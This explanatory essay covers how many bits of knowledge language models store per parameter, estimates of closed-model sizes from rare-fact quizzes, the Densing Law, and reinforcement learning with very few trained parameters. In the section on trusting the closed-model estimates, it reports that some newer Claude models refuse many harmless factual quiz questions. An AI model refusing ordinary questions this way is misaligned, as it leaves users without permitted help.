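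Language models soon passed a billion bits of capacity. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, came out in 2019 with 1.56 billion parameters. It had room for about 3.1 billion bits of facts at 2 bits per parameter, or 5.6 billion bits of random text at 3.6 bits per parameter. It could write fluent paragraphs, but it often drifted off topic, couldn't reliably add three-digit numbers and couldn't do most of the work that people do. So a machine can have room for as many bits as a person remembers and still lack a person's abilities.

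GPT-2 XL may have stored much less than it could. At the rates that Allen-Zhu and Li measured when the training text included junk, it would have held between 78 million and 1.25 billion bits of useful facts, so it may have known less than an adult does. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023, is a better test because it would have held 3.5 billion bits even at the lowest of those rates. It too lacked many ordinary human skills.

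Merkle could still be right, because his prediction depended on finding the correct organization. GPT-2 XL's failures show that OpenAI's training methods in 2019 didn't produce those skills, not that 1.56 billion parameters are too few. They also don't show that a machine needs a billion bits, since it could do many jobs without anything like a person's memories of their own life.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

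Many companies keep the sizes of their models secret. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, used bit counts to estimate them. If facts take up parameters, the number of rare facts a model knows should give some idea of how many parameters it has. Li published the approach in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026 and later revised the paper heavily.

Li calls a fact "incompressible" if a model can't work it out from other things it knows. Someone who knows only that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025 needs about 9 more bits to give the year, and can't get them by reasoning.

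The quiz has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata and ask for facts such as the founding years of museums and bridges. A further 345 name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Li added the other 97 by hand or from other sources.

Li sorted the questions by giving them to six models of increasing ability, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second didn't. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

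Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Li's published estimates correspond to this line:

score (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points to a model's score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for the number of parameters. A score of 70% gives 10^((70 − 24.2)/15.9), or about 760 billion parameters. One extra point on the quiz raises the estimate by 16%, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated size.

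When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% error band is about a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The worst prediction was about 490 billion parameters for a model with 70 billion.

The line is fitted to the scores of models of known size, without using either 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter, so its good fit doesn't confirm either figure. The fit shows that larger models know more rare facts, which would be true even if they stored only a tenth of a bit per parameter.

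Besides size, the fame of the subject also matters. For 78 of the questions, Li found a correlation of 0.77 between the share of models that knew the answer and the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page. Fame helps more with some facts than others. For the most prominent subjects, models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of questions about founding years, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

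The quiz also supports Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that mixture-of-experts models can store facts in parameters they rarely use. Across 41 such models, the total number of parameters explained quiz scores better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (R² = 0.41). Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that part of this gap arises because most of the models have similar numbers of active parameters, so that number can explain little of the variation in scores. In the first version of the quiz, the typical error in estimated size was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones, a much smaller difference.

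### How far to trust the estimates for closed models

The table shows some of Li's revised estimates for closed models.

| Model | Score | 90% band for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

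Claude Opus 4.8's score makes it look several times smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, probably because it refuses to answer far more often and a refusal scores zero, just like a wrong answer. The same thing happened with an earlier pair of Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% and refused 85% of them. Taken at face value, these scores would mean the newer model is more than 20 times smaller. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds, although a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

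The first version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that spread widely online. Sturgeon and Chan reran the code and found two serious problems. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that guessed at everything could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code changed them to zero. This raised the scores of small models and flattened the line, so each extra point implied a larger increase in size.

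About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Some asked about a researcher who shared a name with several others. When Sturgeon and Chan fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They argue that the method is very sensitive to choices like these and warn against treating 1.5 trillion as the right answer.

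Li agreed. He replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and website in about four days, and that he had published without any review. He listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different reasonable scoring rules, and concluded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

The revision removes the penalty for wrong answers and drops 89 faulty questions. It puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, though Li's reply had given 7.6 trillion with no penalty. The bands in the table reflect only how far open models scatter around the line, not changes to the scoring rule or the questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Li also had very few open models above a trillion parameters to fit the line to.

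### The Densing Law

A model's size says much less about its skills, because developers keep getting better performance out of the same number of parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this improvement with what they call capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual parameters

A model with 2 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it does as well as a reference model with 6 billion would. To find the reference sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained small models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters and measured how their loss on test answers fell as the models got larger. They used other companies' models to work out what score goes with each loss.

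They applied this to 29 open models, using tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. One model with 2.4 billion parameters matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is an elevenfold increase every year.

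The exact rate is doubtful. The reference models all had fewer than a billion parameters, so the method extrapolates a long way to assign sizes to large models. Sturgeon and Chan also suggest that developers may simply be spending more computation on training small models. The direction of the trend is much less doubtful, since small models have clearly improved.

The amount of factual knowledge a model stores per parameter can't double every 3.5 months for long. If a model stored 2 bits per parameter, three doublings would bring it to 16 bits, the most a 16-bit parameter can hold, in 10.5 months.

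Li tested whether knowledge of rare facts was following the Densing Law. He compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, adjusting for their sizes. If the law applied, scores on his quiz should have risen by about 1.3 points a month among models of the same size. They rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33, which is consistent with no change.

He made the same adjustment to scores that companies had published for other tests.

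| Test | Material | Models | Monthly change at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions on many subjects | 25 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU | Questions on many subjects | 30 | +0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 points |

Scores rose faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Sturgeon and Chan, who criticized the size estimates, tried to eliminate the flat trend for rare facts by changing the analysis in several ways, but it remained each time. The models' growing caution doesn't seem to explain the trend either. More frequent refusals could hide an improvement in the revised scores, but the original scoring penalized wrong answers, which favors models that refuse, and it also showed no improvement.

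The data support the conclusion that developers didn't fit more rare facts into each parameter during those three years, but not Li's broader conclusion that factual knowledge doesn't compress. Models trained on the open web probably store well under 2 bits of useful facts per parameter, so they may have room for more. Developers may not have tried to use that room, because obscure facts are worth little to most customers. One reader of Sturgeon and Chan's post expects companies to put less effort into such facts. If they do, Li's line would give sizes that are too low for new models.

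### Does reasoning need fewer parameters?

Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, for procedures such as reasoning, and for language. In his account, better training shrinks the shares for procedures and language but not for facts. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether facts and reasoning place different demands on a model.

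With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The number of calculations is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. With 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, for example, a developer can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million on 5 billion. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters, using from 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations to 500 times as many. They looked for the best balance of model size and amount of text for answering factual questions and for writing code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

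Extra parameters helped more with factual questions, while extra training text helped more with code. Part of the difference came from the training data, which contained about three times as much factual text as code. When the researchers increased the share of code, the best model size for code increased. But even when the shares were equal, the best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for code. The researchers think this is because facts are harder to compress.

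This suggests that reasoning depends less on parameter count than factual knowledge does, but it still depends on it, since code also benefits from more parameters when there is more code to learn from. The experiments with equal shares used only the smallest budget, and writing code takes a lot of factual knowledge, such as the names of commands. Still, the result agrees with the findings on looped models, which reasoned better when they reused their layers but stored no more facts.

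### How few bits can improve reasoning?

Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in reasoning while giving models very little information. A yes-or-no reward for a final answer carries at most 1 bit, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens to reach that answer. The reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each reward carries 0.08 bits on average, and if it always fails, the rewards carry no information.

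Rewards provide few bits in total. For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. The rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 5.3 million attempts, and so from at most about 660 kilobytes of rewards. Thinking Machines predicted that a small adapter could store everything this kind of training teaches. In their experiments, training a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters.

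Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. In their method, each trained parameter controls how far many of the model's weights move together, in a pattern fixed before training. They trained a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters on difficult math problems and tested it on six sets of problems. The sizes below assume 16 bits per parameter.

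| Parameters trained | Size of the change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 122 billion bits | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement that came from training all the model's parameters. On grade-school problems, a model with 13 trained parameters scored 91%, but the size of that gain is unclear because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

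Training could add at most 208 bits to the model, fewer than it takes to record the order of a shuffled deck of cards. In the grade-school experiment, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards contained up to 90,000 bits, far more than the 13 parameters could store.

An update of 208 bits can improve a model's mathematical reasoning without containing all the knowledge that reasoning requires. Similarly, a reminder to check every step takes very few bits, and it helps only a student who already knows the math. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Consistent with this explanation, larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar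 problems in their earlier training.

Training on worked solutions was much less effective than reinforcement learning at this size. With 13 parameters, it brought the score on grade-school problems to 83%, and it needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning. A worked solution contains many bits about wording and layout that don't affect whether the answer is right, and nothing in the training marks which details matter. Worked solutions can be very effective with larger adapters. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports that models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained strong reasoning ability from adapters trained on the solutions of more capable models.

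*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined small models before and after reinforcement learning on a logical task. The training changed which of the task's concepts had the most influence partway through the network, but it didn't add or remove information about them. The study covered only one task and could have missed reasoning that appears only while the model is writing out its answer.

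These results suggest that reinforcement learning works best when a model is already close to being able to do a task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author calls it speculative, argues that the few bits in a reward have a large effect because they all concern success at the task. Predicting text supplies far more bits, but most of them don't concern the task. The essay also argues that so few bits couldn't teach a model a language from scratch. Tan and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since reinforcement learning stored none of the random numbers that the model couldn't guess.

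A small update also comes with a kind of guarantee. There are only 2²⁰⁸ possible settings of 13 parameters at 16 bits each, which limits how well any of them could fit the training problems by luck. A standard formula gives the largest likely drop in score between the training problems and new ones of the same kind, at 95% confidence:

drop = √((208 × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 7,500)) ≈ 0.10

A model that got 91% of the training problems right would therefore get at least about 81% of new ones right. For an adapter with 3 million parameters, the formula allows a drop of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) develops a fuller version that also accounts for the randomness in a model's answers. The simple version assumes the original model had never seen the training problems, which may not be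 true of Qwen.

The 13-parameter result means that a model's abilities can change a great deal while its size and store of facts stay almost the same, so neither a parameter count nor a quiz on rare facts would have predicted the improvement. It is uncertain how much a model can improve this way, because the experiments covered only mathematics and measured gains on problems the original model could sometimes solve.

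### Knowledge outside the parameters

Models can also use facts that their parameters don't hold. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. English Wikipedia takes up about 23 gigabytes, or about 3 gigabytes if compressed to 1 bit per character. A model with a billion parameters could store only about 2 billion bits of facts, less than a tenth of the compressed size, but with retrieval it could look up anything in Wikipedia.

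A small model with a search engine could do very well on Li's quiz, which weakens the link between size and knowledge that his method depends on. Li thinks the closed models he tested weren't searching, because none got more than about 28% of the hardest questions right. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't rule out a system that searched only occasionally.

Some models have a separate internal memory, such as the memory banks tested in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*. As with a mixture of experts, the total size of such a model is a better guide to how much knowledge it stores than to how much computation it does per token.

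Looking facts up only partly substitutes for knowing them. A doctor who remembers a rare disease may recognize it from a patient's symptoms, while one who has only a reference book has to think of looking for it. A model that relies on search likewise needs enough knowledge to choose good search terms and judge the results. But the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use biology facts they had never learned if the prompt contained them. A test of what a model knows by itself can therefore greatly underestimate what it can do with the right documents.
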